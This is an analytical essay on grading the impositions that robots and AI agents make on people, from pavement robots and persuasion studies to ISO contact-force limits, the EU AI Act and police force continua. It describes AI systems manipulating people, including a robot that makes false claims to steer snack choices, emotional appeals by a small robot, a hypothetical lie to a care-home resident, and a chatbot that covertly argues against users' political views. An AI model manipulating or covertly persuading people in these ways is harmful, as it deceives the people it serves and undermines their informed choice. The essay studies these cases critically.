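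For *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (2022), Gehrke, Russo and colleagues filmed delivery robots at ten places on a university campus in Arizona. In 187 hours of video they found 201 unplanned encounters in which a person and a robot passed through the same spot within five seconds of each other. They classed 40 of these as dangerous because the gap was 1.5 seconds or less, and 38 of the 40 involved pedestrians. In twelve cases there was no gap, meaning that the two collided or that part of the person was directly above the robot.

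Pedestrians took evasive action in 113 of their 169 encounters, nearly always by swerving. The count leaves out everyone who passed at a comfortable distance, so it doesn't show that two-thirds of all passers-by had to swerve. For *Navigating Shared Space*, Marohn (2025) watched 25 pedestrians meet robots in West Hollywood, and 16 of them veered, slowed or stopped. That sample is too small to support a percentage, but the result is consistent with the larger count.

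People swerve around each other too, but robots may be less likely to give way. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week walking alongside delivery robots in each of two districts of Seoul. They report that people consistently gave way and that the robots rarely did. The robots sounded a car horn or played a polite recorded request to pass, which people may find harder to refuse when the robot is right in front of them. Cheon and Shin describe these findings as partial and give no counts. Gehrke and colleagues' totals suggest that the robots in Arizona did often react, mostly by stopping, but a pedestrian still has to walk around a robot that stops in the middle of a path. A rule about distance would therefore also need to specify who has to move.

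A limit for each robot also misses the effect of several together. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that a group of delivery robots blocked a pavement in Chicago at the end of August 2026. The operator, Coco, said that an error had made them all change route at once as they left their station. Even if each robot had kept a metre away from every person, the group would still have been in the way. Information can have a similar combined effect, since facts that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when someone puts them together.

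Some people can't easily step aside for a robot. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) notes that delivery robots struggle with some of the same pavement features as people with mobility disabilities, and may become obstacles themselves. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023) reports that residents raised similar worries during a 2021 trial in Pittsburgh. The trial's records list 17 incidents. In one, a robot collided with a seated café customer, but most involved people kicking, tipping over or vandalising robots. Customers ordered only nine deliveries. The company simulated another 1,400 with empty robots, partly to create more encounters with pedestrians, who had no way of telling that the robots were empty.

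Nobody can ask every pedestrian for consent, so public authorities give it on their behalf. In October 2026 the British campaign group Living Streets called for a ban on pavement robots, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026). It cited a YouGov poll in which 60% of respondents said the robots should not be on pavements, but gave neither the sample size nor the dates. The government says the robots already operate in partnership with local authorities, and that local leaders will decide whether to hold new trials.

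The chief executive of Deliveroo, which is about to start using such robots, says that people's fears fade once they see the robots on the streets, where the machines "blend in". He may be right that people will stop noticing the robots, but people could still be the ones who have to move. The robots that Cheon and Shin followed had been running for more than a year, and people were still stepping out of their way.

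## When does influence become an imposition?

A pedestrian who steps off the pavement to let a delivery robot pass has changed course because of it, even though the robot didn't argue with her or rearrange her options. An agent can therefore influence people just by being present, which is awkward for a scale that puts presence at level 2 and nudging at level 3. "Nudging" is also a narrow name for everything between standing beside someone and taking hold of her, because that range includes telling her a fact, arguing with her, rearranging her choices, deceiving her and threatening her.

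### Five kinds of influence

Suppose the care-home robot's job is to get a resident to take her evening tablet. It could do this in at least five ways.

| Kind of influence | What the robot does | Pushes for one choice? | Open? | Relies on sound reasons? | Easy to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Announces that the tablet is due at eight | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persuading | Urges her to take it because her blood pressure is high | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
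| Nudging | Puts the tablet next to her tea | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Manipulating | Falsely claims that her daughter will be upset if she skips it | Yes | No | No | Yes, on the surface |
| Coercing | Keeps the dining room locked until she takes it | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Informing and persuading both openly give the resident something true to think about, and differ only in their aim. Nudging differs from persuading because it works without giving reasons. For example, putting a tablet beside their cup makes the resident more likely to take it, because people tend to pick up what is in front of them.

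An influence, even a nudge, is manipulation if it works only while the person doesn't know how she is being influenced. If the robot explained why it had put the tablet there, the resident might well take it anyway, but the lie about her daughter would stop working once she knew it was a lie. Some philosophers are stricter and object to any nudge that exploits inattention, even a disclosed one.

Manipulation differs from coercion in that it leaves the person free to refuse. The robot hides nothing from the resident when it locks the door. The locked door gives her a reason to take the tablet, but the robot created that reason, and it has nothing to do with whether the tablet is good for her.

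These features don't produce a single ranking. Informing is clearly the mildest, but manipulation is less open than coercion and leaves people freer to refuse. A resident who is locked out of dinner knows what to complain about, while one who is deceived still gets dinner and never complains because she doesn't know she was deceived. Ranking manipulation against coercion requires someone to decide whether openness or freedom to refuse matters more, so level 3 is itself only partially ordered.

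### When presence does the persuading

In one experiment, volunteers moved books around with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. They readily greeted it and cooperated with it in both cases. But when the robot was in the room, they were more likely to carry out an unusual request to throw books away, and they gave it more personal space.

Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, found a similar pattern across 33 experiments. Robots were more persuasive in the same room as people than on a screen. People responded no differently to a filmed robot than to an animated character on a screen, which suggests that sharing a room matters more than having a body. Li compared the direction of the effects but did not average their sizes, so the survey doesn't show how much persuasive power presence adds.

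*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) complicates this. It combined 34 studies and found no significant difference between robots in the room and robots on screens or in virtual reality. But it looked at how human-like and socially present the robots seemed and how engaged people were, not at persuasion. It also cites an earlier meta-analysis in which a physical robot affected objectively measured outcomes but not self-reported ones. If that is right, a robot's presence may change what people do without their noticing, so asking them whether it influenced them would be a poor check.

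A more imposing robot isn't necessarily more persuasive. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) told 44 students that an experiment was over and left them waiting for their course credits. A robot shaped like a service table then drove in, stopped 110 cm away and presented a tablet inviting them to answer 300 questions. The robot was 95 cm tall for half the students and 132 cm tall for the other half. Students who met the short robot answered 132.9 questions on average, compared with 80.6 for the tall one. They also reported less discomfort, 1.87 on a nine-point scale compared with 2.74.

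The difference is on the borderline of statistical significance (p = 0.05). The published figures imply that the robot's height explains about 9% of the variation in answers that remains after adjusting for the students' own height and age. None of the students gave the robot's appearance as their reason, and they mostly said they wanted to help or were curious. If the finding holds up, shortening a robot to make its presence easier to bear may also make it better at getting people to do tedious work for it, which would reduce the imposition on level 2 but increase it on level 3.

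Bickmore, Arjmand and Terzioglu (2026), in *Relational Appliances*, put a human-sized robotic head inside a refrigerator. Their 21 volunteers watched comedy clips in a laboratory flat and fetched a snack during each of five breaks. The head recommended a healthy snack to 13 of them and only chatted about refrigerators with the other eight. A hidden operator triggered everything it said.

The 13 volunteers took the recommended snack 54.9% of the time, compared with the 21.3% that Bickmore and colleagues expected by chance from the control group's choices. The effect was large, about 1.4 standard deviations, but the sample was very small. The volunteers also chose faster, in 14.3 seconds on average instead of 21.4. Healthy snacks made up 73.1% of their choices and 56.3% of the control group's, but that difference could easily be due to chance, so it is less clear whether they ate better overall.

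The robot could also look towards food, and some volunteers said afterwards that this had affected them. One of them was in the control group, where the robot wasn't supposed to recommend anything. This volunteer noticed it looking at the yogurt, looked there too, and started wondering whether to have some. The only evidence that gaze had an effect comes from interviews, because Bickmore and colleagues didn't test it separately from speech.

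The control group's robot still shows why presence and nudging overlap. A care home might permit a robot to be in a room but not to nudge anyone, yet a robot with a face has to look somewhere, and its gaze can influence people's choices. Permission for level 2 then includes a little of level 3, regardless of the licence's terms. The reverse isn't true, because a chatbot can steer someone's choices without being near her.

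### Tactics that people like

The refrigerator robot's lines fell under several rows of the table. It gave protein as one reason to choose oats. It also warned that the yogurt would soon run out and told people that all the other volunteers had chosen fruit, which is very unlikely to have been true every time. Yet across both groups, people gave the robot an average of 6.19 out of 7 for how much they liked it and 2.10 for how annoying it was. Of the 17 who said whether they would want one at home, 13 said yes. One volunteer was glad not to have to think about what to eat.

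People who cared less about a healthy diet followed the advice more often (r = −.48). This could mean that the robot helped those with the most to gain, or that it overrode those who least shared its goal. Compliance rates and popularity aren't enough to tell which.

A robot can also appeal to people's affection for it. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (Xu, van der Horst and colleagues, 2025), 135 people played a guessing game with Misty, a 36 cm robot with big eyes and a childlike voice. Misty then urged them to get up and walk around during a five-minute break. It told some of them about the health benefits of moving. It told others that moving would make it happy, while its screen showed a slightly concerned face. The second group stayed active longer.

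In an earlier study that Xu and colleagues describe, people watched videos of a robot using similar tactics. They found the emotional appeals less appropriate than the health advice, and the appeals also did less to make them intend to move. The two studies differ in more than whether the robot was in the room, but a tactic people would object to as spectators may work on them when they are face to face with a small robot that seems to want something. Unless Misty can be happy, the appeal also gives people a false reason to walk, which brings it close to manipulation even though the walk was good for them.

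Designers have many such tactics to choose from. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change*, identified 24 strategies in 39 studies, from straightforward instructions to exploiting people's sense that they should return a favour. A permission for "encouraging healthy behaviour" would cover nearly all of them.

### Persuasion without a body

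Software can be very persuasive without any physical presence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In the first, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

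Another experiment compared an AI system with professional fundraisers from a British firm. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from quantity. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI system to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Checkable claims in a typical AI conversation also fell from about 37 to 12. Software outside the model can enforce limits on length and speed much more easily than limits on what a message means.

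The results also show a weakness in treating "uses reasons" as a sign of respect. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and how much people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Someone who faces 37 claims in 15 minutes is free to weigh each one, but probably can't. The sheer number of claims can therefore move open argument towards manipulation, without any single moment at which it becomes dishonest.

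Among people the researchers surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI system's effect on donations was also gone about four and a half months later.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when an everyday assistant covertly tries to change its users' political views. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of them finished with a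 single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question about supporting a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue about basic income. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the subject came up, the passages naming it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users who probably gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, but their opinions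 did not change more.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the covert method. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, but many of the covert arguments were weeks old when they measured their effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up shows how much persuasion can fade. Timing doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, still less than a third of the open effect. That group wasn't random, so the figure is only a rough guide.

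Most people would surely object more to the covert chatbot, even though it changed opinions much less than the open conversation did. They would be using an assistant for recipes or budgeting while somebody else used it to change their politics. In the open conversation, people could see the attempt to persuade them and could argue back. A permission scale based on effect size would allow the covert chatbot before it allowed the open conversation.

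Effect size still matters for harm. Velez and colleagues note that even a small shift could matter in a close election, and a company with millions of users could produce one. But an imposition on one person has to be measured separately from damage to a society. Someone whose assistant secretly argues against her has a complaint even if she never changes her mind.

Users partly sensed the covert influence. Compared with people who had the ordinary chatbot, they rated theirs as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, by 0.1 to 0.15 points on five-point scales, but they trusted it just as much. Relying on users to detect such influence and leave would therefore protect few of them.

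### What the public-health ladder measures

Another way to grade influence is by how much choice it leaves. The intervention ladder in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* (2007) does this for government policies. From the bottom rung to the top, with a care-home robot's equivalents for a resident who eats too many biscuits, it runs:

| Rung | Public-health example | What the robot might do |
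|---|---|---|
| Do nothing or monitor | Track rates of a disease | Record what she eats |
| Provide information | Campaign for people to walk more | Tell her how much sugar is in a biscuit |
| Enable choice | Build cycle lanes | Fetch fruit that she can't reach |
| Change the default | Serve a healthier side dish unless diners ask for chips | Bring fruit unless she asks for biscuits |
| Use incentives | Give tax breaks on bicycles | Offer her a film for choosing fruit |
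| Use disincentives | Tax cigarettes | Charge her extra for biscuits |
| Restrict choice | Remove unhealthy ingredients from food | Leave biscuits off the trolley |
| Eliminate choice | Isolate infectious patients by law | Serve her one fixed meal |

The ladder makes finer distinctions than a single "nudging" level, which would cover changing the default and perhaps little else. But it grades only the freedom to choose otherwise, which is one of several features that separate kinds of influence. It has no rung for deception, so a robot that falsely told the resident a biscuit could kill her would count as "providing information", the second-lowest rung. A government can perhaps leave openness off its ladder because its policies are usually public, but an agent speaks to people one at a time, often with nobody else listening.

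Critics of the ladder have a different complaint, that it counts only lost liberty. *Snakes and ladders* argues that this clashes with the values in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' own report. The council says the state has a duty to help people lead healthy lives and to reduce inequalities, and a policy high on the ladder can serve those aims well. *A balanced intervention ladder* adds that even John Stuart Mill's account of liberty would count some interventions as gains. Mill thought that a passer-by could hold someone back from an unsafe bridge without really infringing that person's liberty, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. Much the same defence applies to the care-home robot that catches a falling resident.

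The ladder's defenders can reply that a higher rung only calls for more justification. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes the ladder as useful for thinking about whether policies are acceptable and justified, and lists it alongside separate advice on consent and intrusion. The Council's *Public health ten years on* cites the ladder as one reason the 2007 report has lasted, and counts even critical references to the report as evidence of its influence. A lasting idea may be easy to remember, which is useful in a permission system, but that doesn't answer the objection.

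A more substantial reply from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine is that the rungs also reflect how much effort people must make before a policy benefits them. Smoke-free laws can do more good than health warnings because they also help people who never read a warning. Likewise, a resident with dementia may get nothing from a robot's clear explanation of sugar but benefit greatly from being served fruit. This makes the ladder more useful, but it also supports much of the critics' point, since the mildest method may help her least.

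### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act treats manipulation as a matter of crossing a line. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has forbidden anyone to place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- It deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The objective or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
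- This causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- It does so in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group of people.

This ban in the Act applies only if a system meets every condition, whereas a graded scale could let a great deal of deception make up for a small amount of harm. The developer doesn't have to intend to distort anyone's behaviour, as long as the system has that effect.

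Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, which makes it especially relevant to a care home. The ban doesn't require a hidden or deceptive technique, but the system must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

The harm condition leaves a lot of manipulation legal under these bans. Suppose the robot's lie about the daughter gets the resident to take a prescribed tablet that does her good. The robot has deceived her and changed her decision, but it would be hard to show significant harm. If the same lie got her to sign away her savings, the ban would probably apply. The robot interferes with her judgement in the same way both times, but the law treats the two cases differently because their outcomes differ.

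The Act's recitals, which explain how to read its articles, also say that the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards, such as those on explicit consent. To defend the lie on this basis, a care home would have to explain how the resident had consented to being deceived.

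## How can physical contact be graded?

An engineer can measure physical contact by pressing a robot's hand against a gauge and reading the force in newtons (a small apple weighs about one newton). A push of 100 newtons is twice as strong as a push of 50. Factories already use these units to decide how a robot may move around people. Deception has no unit, so a court applying the AI Act has to judge how badly a lie distorted someone's decision. Physical action is therefore the level of the proposed scale most likely to form a true continuum.

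### Keeping a protective distance

The main rules are in ISO 10218-2, the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for industrial robots. The current edition (ISO, 2025) absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier document on robots that share a workspace with people. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola et al., 2026) describes the standard's two most relevant methods. Speed and separation monitoring prevents contact by slowing the robot so that it always keeps a protective distance from people. Power and force limiting allows contact but limits how hard the robot can hit someone.

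To find the protective distance S, engineers add six terms, which *Safe physical HRI* (2019) takes from ISO/TS 15066:

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Zₕ + Zᵣ

In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot approaches at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react, then brakes at 2 metres per second squared and stops after another 0.5 seconds.

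| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) | 1.12 m |
| Sᵣ | How far the robot travels before it starts braking | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 m |
| Sₛ | How far the robot travels while braking | 1.0² ÷ (2 × 2.0) | 0.25 m |
| C + Zₕ + Zᵣ | How far a body part can reach past the sensors before they detect it, plus the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | Given | 0.33 m |
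| S | Protective distance | Sum | 1.90 m |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's walking. If worn brakes slowed the robot only half as quickly, the distance would grow to 2.95 metres.

With the other figures unchanged, a care-home robot moving at 0.4 metres per second would need to stay 1.09 metres from someone walking towards it, but only 0.45 metres from a resident who was certain to stay in her chair. Volunteers in the stopping-distance experiment usually halted a robot moving at that speed before it came that close.

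Keeping the distance can also slow a robot's work considerably. In Parma and colleagues' simulations, a robot arm that followed a standard version of the rule averaged 15% of its planned speed. Some tasks, such as taking a resident's arm, also require the robot to come closer than a metre.

### Turning a force limit into a speed limit

Power and force limiting starts from the most force that a part of the body should have to bear. A robot can't measure the force of a collision until it has hit someone, so engineers convert the limit into a maximum speed before impact. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive the conversion in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* by treating the robot and the body part as two masses, with the person's flesh as a spring between them.

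The robot squeezes the spring until both masses are moving at the same speed. The force is then at its peak, and the spring holds the energy that the moving masses have lost. Setting the two amounts of energy equal gives:

½μv² = F² ÷ 2k, so v = F ÷ √(kμ)

Here v is the robot's maximum speed relative to the person, F is the permitted force in newtons, and k is the stiffness of the body part in newtons per metre. The reduced mass μ is given by 1/μ = 1/mᵣ + 1/mₕ, where mᵣ is the effective mass of the robot and mₕ is that of the body part. ISO/TS 15066 estimates mᵣ as the mass of the robot's payload plus half the mass of its moving parts.

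Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022) work through an example in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*. A UR10e, an industrial arm, hits the back of a hand that can't move away. The arm's moving parts weigh about 30 kg, so mᵣ is 15 kg. An immovable hand behaves as if it had infinite mass, which makes 1/mₕ zero and μ also 15 kg. The hand's stiffness is 75,000 newtons per metre, and the limit for the first half-second is 280 newtons:

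v = 280 ÷ √(75,000 × 15) = 0.26 metres per second

If the arm keeps pressing on the trapped hand, the limit falls to 140 newtons and the maximum speed to 0.13 metres per second. A hand that is free to recoil has an effective mass of 0.6 kg, which reduces μ to 0.58 kg. The 280-newton limit then allows 1.35 metres per second, about ten times the maximum for a hand that stays trapped.

The standard calls clamping "quasi-static contact" and a brief blow from which the body part can recoil "transient contact". The limits also depend on the part of the body. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023) list the force, stiffness and mass for twelve regions in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*. The brief limit is twice the lasting one, except for the face and the skull, where it is the same. Applying the formula to the same 15 kg robot gives these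 speeds:

| Body part | Lasting force limit | Brief force limit | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass | Maximum speed for a brief blow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 75 | 4.4 kg | 0.13 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 | 40 kg | 0.54 m/s |
| Lower arm | 160 N | 320 N | 40 | 2 kg | 1.20 m/s |
| Neck | 150 N | 300 N | 50 | 1.2 kg | 1.27 m/s |
| Hand | 140 N | 280 N | 75 | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |

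Physical contact can be measured, but someone still has to choose which unit to rank it by, because these body parts rank differently by force than by speed. The hand and the chest have the same force limits, but the robot may hit the hand two and a half times as fast. The model even allows a faster blow to the neck than to the chest, because it treats the neck as a light object that moves out of the way, though few people would rather be hit in the neck. Ranking by pressure would give yet another order. Zanella and colleagues point out that a needle hurts much more than a foam ball that delivers the same energy.

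A robot arm holding a knife is more dangerous than the same arm holding a sponge, so permission to touch someone should cover the task and the tool as well as the robot. ISO has similarly dropped the term "collaborative robot", because engineers can only check whether a particular application is suitable for sharing with people.

### How good are the limits?

The force limits come largely from a study that measured the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain at 29 places on the body. A frail resident might bruise before she felt pain, and one with dementia might not be able to report it.

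The contact model is also rough. Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions and found that robots could sometimes move at up to four times the prescribed speed without exceeding the force limits. Zanella and colleagues warn that the prescribed speed may instead be too fast when a robot traps part of the body, because the standard lowers the permitted force but still calculates the speed as if the body part could recoil. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper named after the earlier document, adds that the document's definitions conflict when a robot strikes a trapped body part only briefly, so engineers must choose between several interpretations.

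These are serious faults, but researchers could find them because the limits are stated in physical units. An engineer can show that a speed limit is wrong by hitting a gauge with a robot, but nobody can run such a test on the claim that nudging belongs at level 3.

A robot that can't detect which part of the body it might hit has to move slowly enough for the worst case, which is usually a trapped face. Zanella and colleagues calculate that this limits one lightweight robot arm to about 0.10 metres per second. If the robot could detect that it would hit only a person's arm or torso, and wouldn't trap it, it could move more than ten times as fast. This would require tracking people's bodies continuously, so permission to move faster would also require permission to collect more data.

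### Outside the factory

According to ISO, the standard doesn't apply to law enforcement, military use, healthcare, aids for people with physical impairments, household products or service robots that the public can reach. It also excludes robots that lift or carry people, and hazards from public access. The care-home robot is outside its scope for several of these reasons. Police robots, which may be the most likely to use force on purpose, are also excluded, although police have their own rankings of force.

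Even as a rough guide, the limits fit care work poorly. Holding up a 60 kg resident takes about 590 newtons, more than four times the limit for lasting contact with the chest, though a robot could spread the load over several parts of the body. The limits are for collisions, and Zanella and colleagues note that standards have paid little attention to continuous contact, such as guiding someone by the arm.

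*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) explains that the standard's distance formula is now in a binding annex, while its table of force limits is formally guidance. But the standard's main text refers to the table and requires installers to measure contact forces and pressures.

ISO 13482 is a separate standard for personal care robots. But in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) observed that existing standards for industrial, service and personal care robots didn't consider members of the public who neither use robots nor know much about them. Many of the bystanders a delivery robot encounters are in this group.

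Humanoids are difficult to certify even in a factory. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (August 2026) describes an installation in which established methods could assess the external sensors and controller, but not the humanoid's own reaction. A humanoid's stopping time depends on how it is balancing and where it is in its stride, so the protective distance is based on the longest stopping time measured in tests. Cutting the power isn't a simple solution, because the humanoid may fall on someone.

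### The same touch for different reasons

Even a perfect measurement of force would miss much of what people mind about touch. In a 2011 experiment by Tiffany Chen and colleagues at Georgia Tech, a robotic nurse touched and wiped the forearms of 56 people. It made the same movements each time, but told some people that it was cleaning their skin and others that it was comforting them. People responded significantly more favourably when told it was cleaning. Those the robot warned before touching them tended to respond less favourably than those it didn't, though this result was inconclusive.

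The volunteers had agreed to take part, and on average they reacted positively whatever the robot told them. The experiment therefore shows that purpose can make an acceptable touch more or less welcome, but not how people react to a touch they have refused. Still, two touches with identical force readings can differ in how much they impose. As with filming, an operator could exploit this by misstating the purpose.

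Consent makes a bigger difference. In English and American law, touching someone without consent can be a battery, a civil wrong, even if it causes no pain or injury. People are expected to put up with ordinary contact, such as a tap on the shoulder or a bump in a crowded corridor. In the English case *Collins v Wilcock* (1984), a police officer who had no power to detain a woman held her arm to stop her walking away, and the court ruled that this was a battery. A robot can't commit a battery, and a claim against its operator would probably depend on whether somebody intended the contact.

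If a resident has told the robot not to touch her, going from no force to one newton matters far more than going from 50 newtons to 51. A resident who has asked for a firm arm on the stairs may find 50 newtons no more of an imposition than one, and a weak grip would be useless to her. Force is therefore a poor measure of imposition. Consent determines whether the robot may touch someone at all, and a force limit becomes useful once that person has consented.

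### Defending people, and defending against robots

Many people would accept a robot intervening against an attacker, even though the attacker doesn't consent. For *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense*, Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues (2023) showed people in Japan and the United States eight short animations in which someone attacked a victim and a defender stepped in. They analysed 548 responses, which rated how acceptable the defence was from 1 to 7.

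Japanese participants found it significantly more acceptable for a humanoid robot to push an attacker who was using lethal force than one who wasn't. The push was the same in both scenes, so the difference came from the threat. Americans' ratings of the two scenes didn't differ significantly. When the attack was lethal, people in both countries preferred a non-lethal defence to a lethal one. They also found a self-driving car less acceptable as the defender than a humanoid robot.

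The animations lasted eight seconds and made clear who was attacking whom. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot might mistake play-fighting for an assault. It might also see a nurse restraining a confused resident and defend the wrong person. Permission to use force in someone's defence would have to depend on how sure the robot is, how urgent the danger is and whether the victim can escape, as well as how much force the robot would use.

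People may also use force against robots. Zhu and colleagues explain that American self-defence law generally requires a person to reasonably believe that physical harm is imminent and to respond in proportion to the threat. The person's belief doesn't have to be correct. Zhu and colleagues argue that because a robot is property, someone could be justified in destroying it over a threat that wouldn't justify killing a person.

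In Zhu and colleagues' main example, a robot quietly follows a tired pedestrian home at night, keeping what its designers consider a safe distance, and then speeds up to overtake. They think the pedestrian could be justified in attacking it. That seems too confident, because the case is hypothetical and a judge might decide that it isn't reasonable to fear a robot overtaking on a pavement. But the example shows how a robot can seem physically threatening without touching anyone.

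Self-defence law gives the proposed order some support. American courts accept a physical threat as grounds for self-defence but, according to Zhu and colleagues, haven't accepted an invasion of privacy. A pedestrian might therefore be allowed to smash a robot that seemed about to ram her, but not one that was filming her. This is only weak evidence that filming is the milder imposition. The law may allow force against the ramming robot because she has no time to do anything else, whereas she can complain about the filming later.

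### Physical acts without contact

An agent can also restrict someone's movement without touching them. A robot parked in a doorway blocks the resident behind it without exerting any force on them, and so does a software agent that locks the door. English law can treat confinement as false imprisonment even if nobody touches the person, but the confinement has to be complete. In *Bird v Jones* (1845), a man whose way was blocked on part of Hammersmith Bridge lost his claim because he was free to go back. By that test, a robot blocking a doorway imprisons someone only if they can't use another exit. A resident in a wheelchair couldn't leave by a side door with three steps, for example, even if a visiting daughter could.

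Switching off equipment can have a similar effect. Suppose a software agent that manages a care home's electricity turns off a resident's wheelchair charger overnight to save money, and she can't leave her room in the morning. If it turned off a machine that supplied her with oxygen, it could kill her. A scale that measured only contact force would score both acts zero, because the agent has no body. Permission for physical action therefore has to cover any command with a physical effect, including one that a chatbot sends to a smart plug.

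Barring a door can protect someone or trap them, depending on which side they are on. Cooney and colleagues imagine a smart home that opens a door for a fleeing victim and raises barriers against the attacker. If it confused the two people, it would shut the victim out.

A robot can also affect people physically by stopping. Engineers usually treat a stopped robot as safe, and some emergency stops cut its power immediately. But a care-home robot that lost power while supporting a resident could drop her, and one that stopped in a doorway during a fire could trap her. Some of these effects can be measured in time, such as minutes behind a locked door or hours without a wheelchair. No formula converts a minute of confinement into newtons, so physical action has no single unit, even though it is the level with the best measurements.

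## What happened when police and courts graded force and intrusion?

Police departments have ranked physical acts for decades without a common unit to measure them. These rankings, called force continua, usually tie each kind of force to how much a person resists. American courts also grade intrusions, requiring stronger evidence for an arrest than for a brief stop. A permission scale for AI agents would borrow from both systems, which have long records.

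### How a force continuum works

Since *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court has required force during an arrest to be "objectively reasonable" in the circumstances. That standard gives officers little guidance on what to do when someone pulls an arm away, so departments write more detailed policies. The National Institute of Justice gives a typical continuum with five levels. The officer's presence is the lowest level and counts as no force. Spoken commands come next, followed by empty-hand force, which ranges from grabs and joint locks to punches and kicks. The fourth level is less-lethal weapons, such as batons, pepper spray and Tasers, and the fifth is lethal force. Officers may move between levels within seconds.

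Many policies also rank what the other person does. Terrill, Paoline and Ingram (2011), in *Assessing Police Use of Force Policy and Outcomes*, surveyed American police and sheriffs' agencies and found 336 that matched levels of force to levels of resistance. The most common way of matching them was:

| What the person does | What the officer may use |
|---|---|
| Complies | Presence and commands |
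| Refuses out loud, or ignores the officer | Soft hands, such as a firm grip |
| Braces, pulls away or flees | Pain, such as pressure on a sensitive point |
| Attacks the officer | Punches, kicks or a baton |
| Makes an attack that could kill | A gun |

None of these agencies required officers to try every lower level first. The table sets a range of levels for each kind of resistance, and the officer chooses within it.

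### Agreement at the ends, not in the middle

Only 68 of the 336 agencies used the version in the table, though force continua in general were common. Terrill and colleagues surveyed 1,083 agencies in 2006 and 2007 and received 662 replies. Of the 641 agencies that said whether they had a continuum, 518 (80.8%) did. In a later paper on the survey, *Examining Less Lethal Force Policy and the Force Continuum*, Terrill and Paoline (2013) concluded that no version was commonly accepted.

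The 476 agencies that described their levels of force in enough detail used 123 different scales, each with three to nine levels. Some of the differences were trivial, such as whether batons and beanbag rounds had separate levels. But ignoring repeated levels of the same kind of force still left 59 different scales.

Agencies mostly agreed about the lowest and highest levels of force. Among the 361 that gave neither pepper spray nor stun devices a level of their own, 97.8% put deadly force on a separate level, and over 86% did the same for presence and commands. They disagreed most about pepper spray. Of the 360 agencies that put it on the same level as another kind of force, 31% grouped it with painful holds, 29% with punches and kicks, and 35% with batons. Twelve grouped it with a soft grip, and six with guns.

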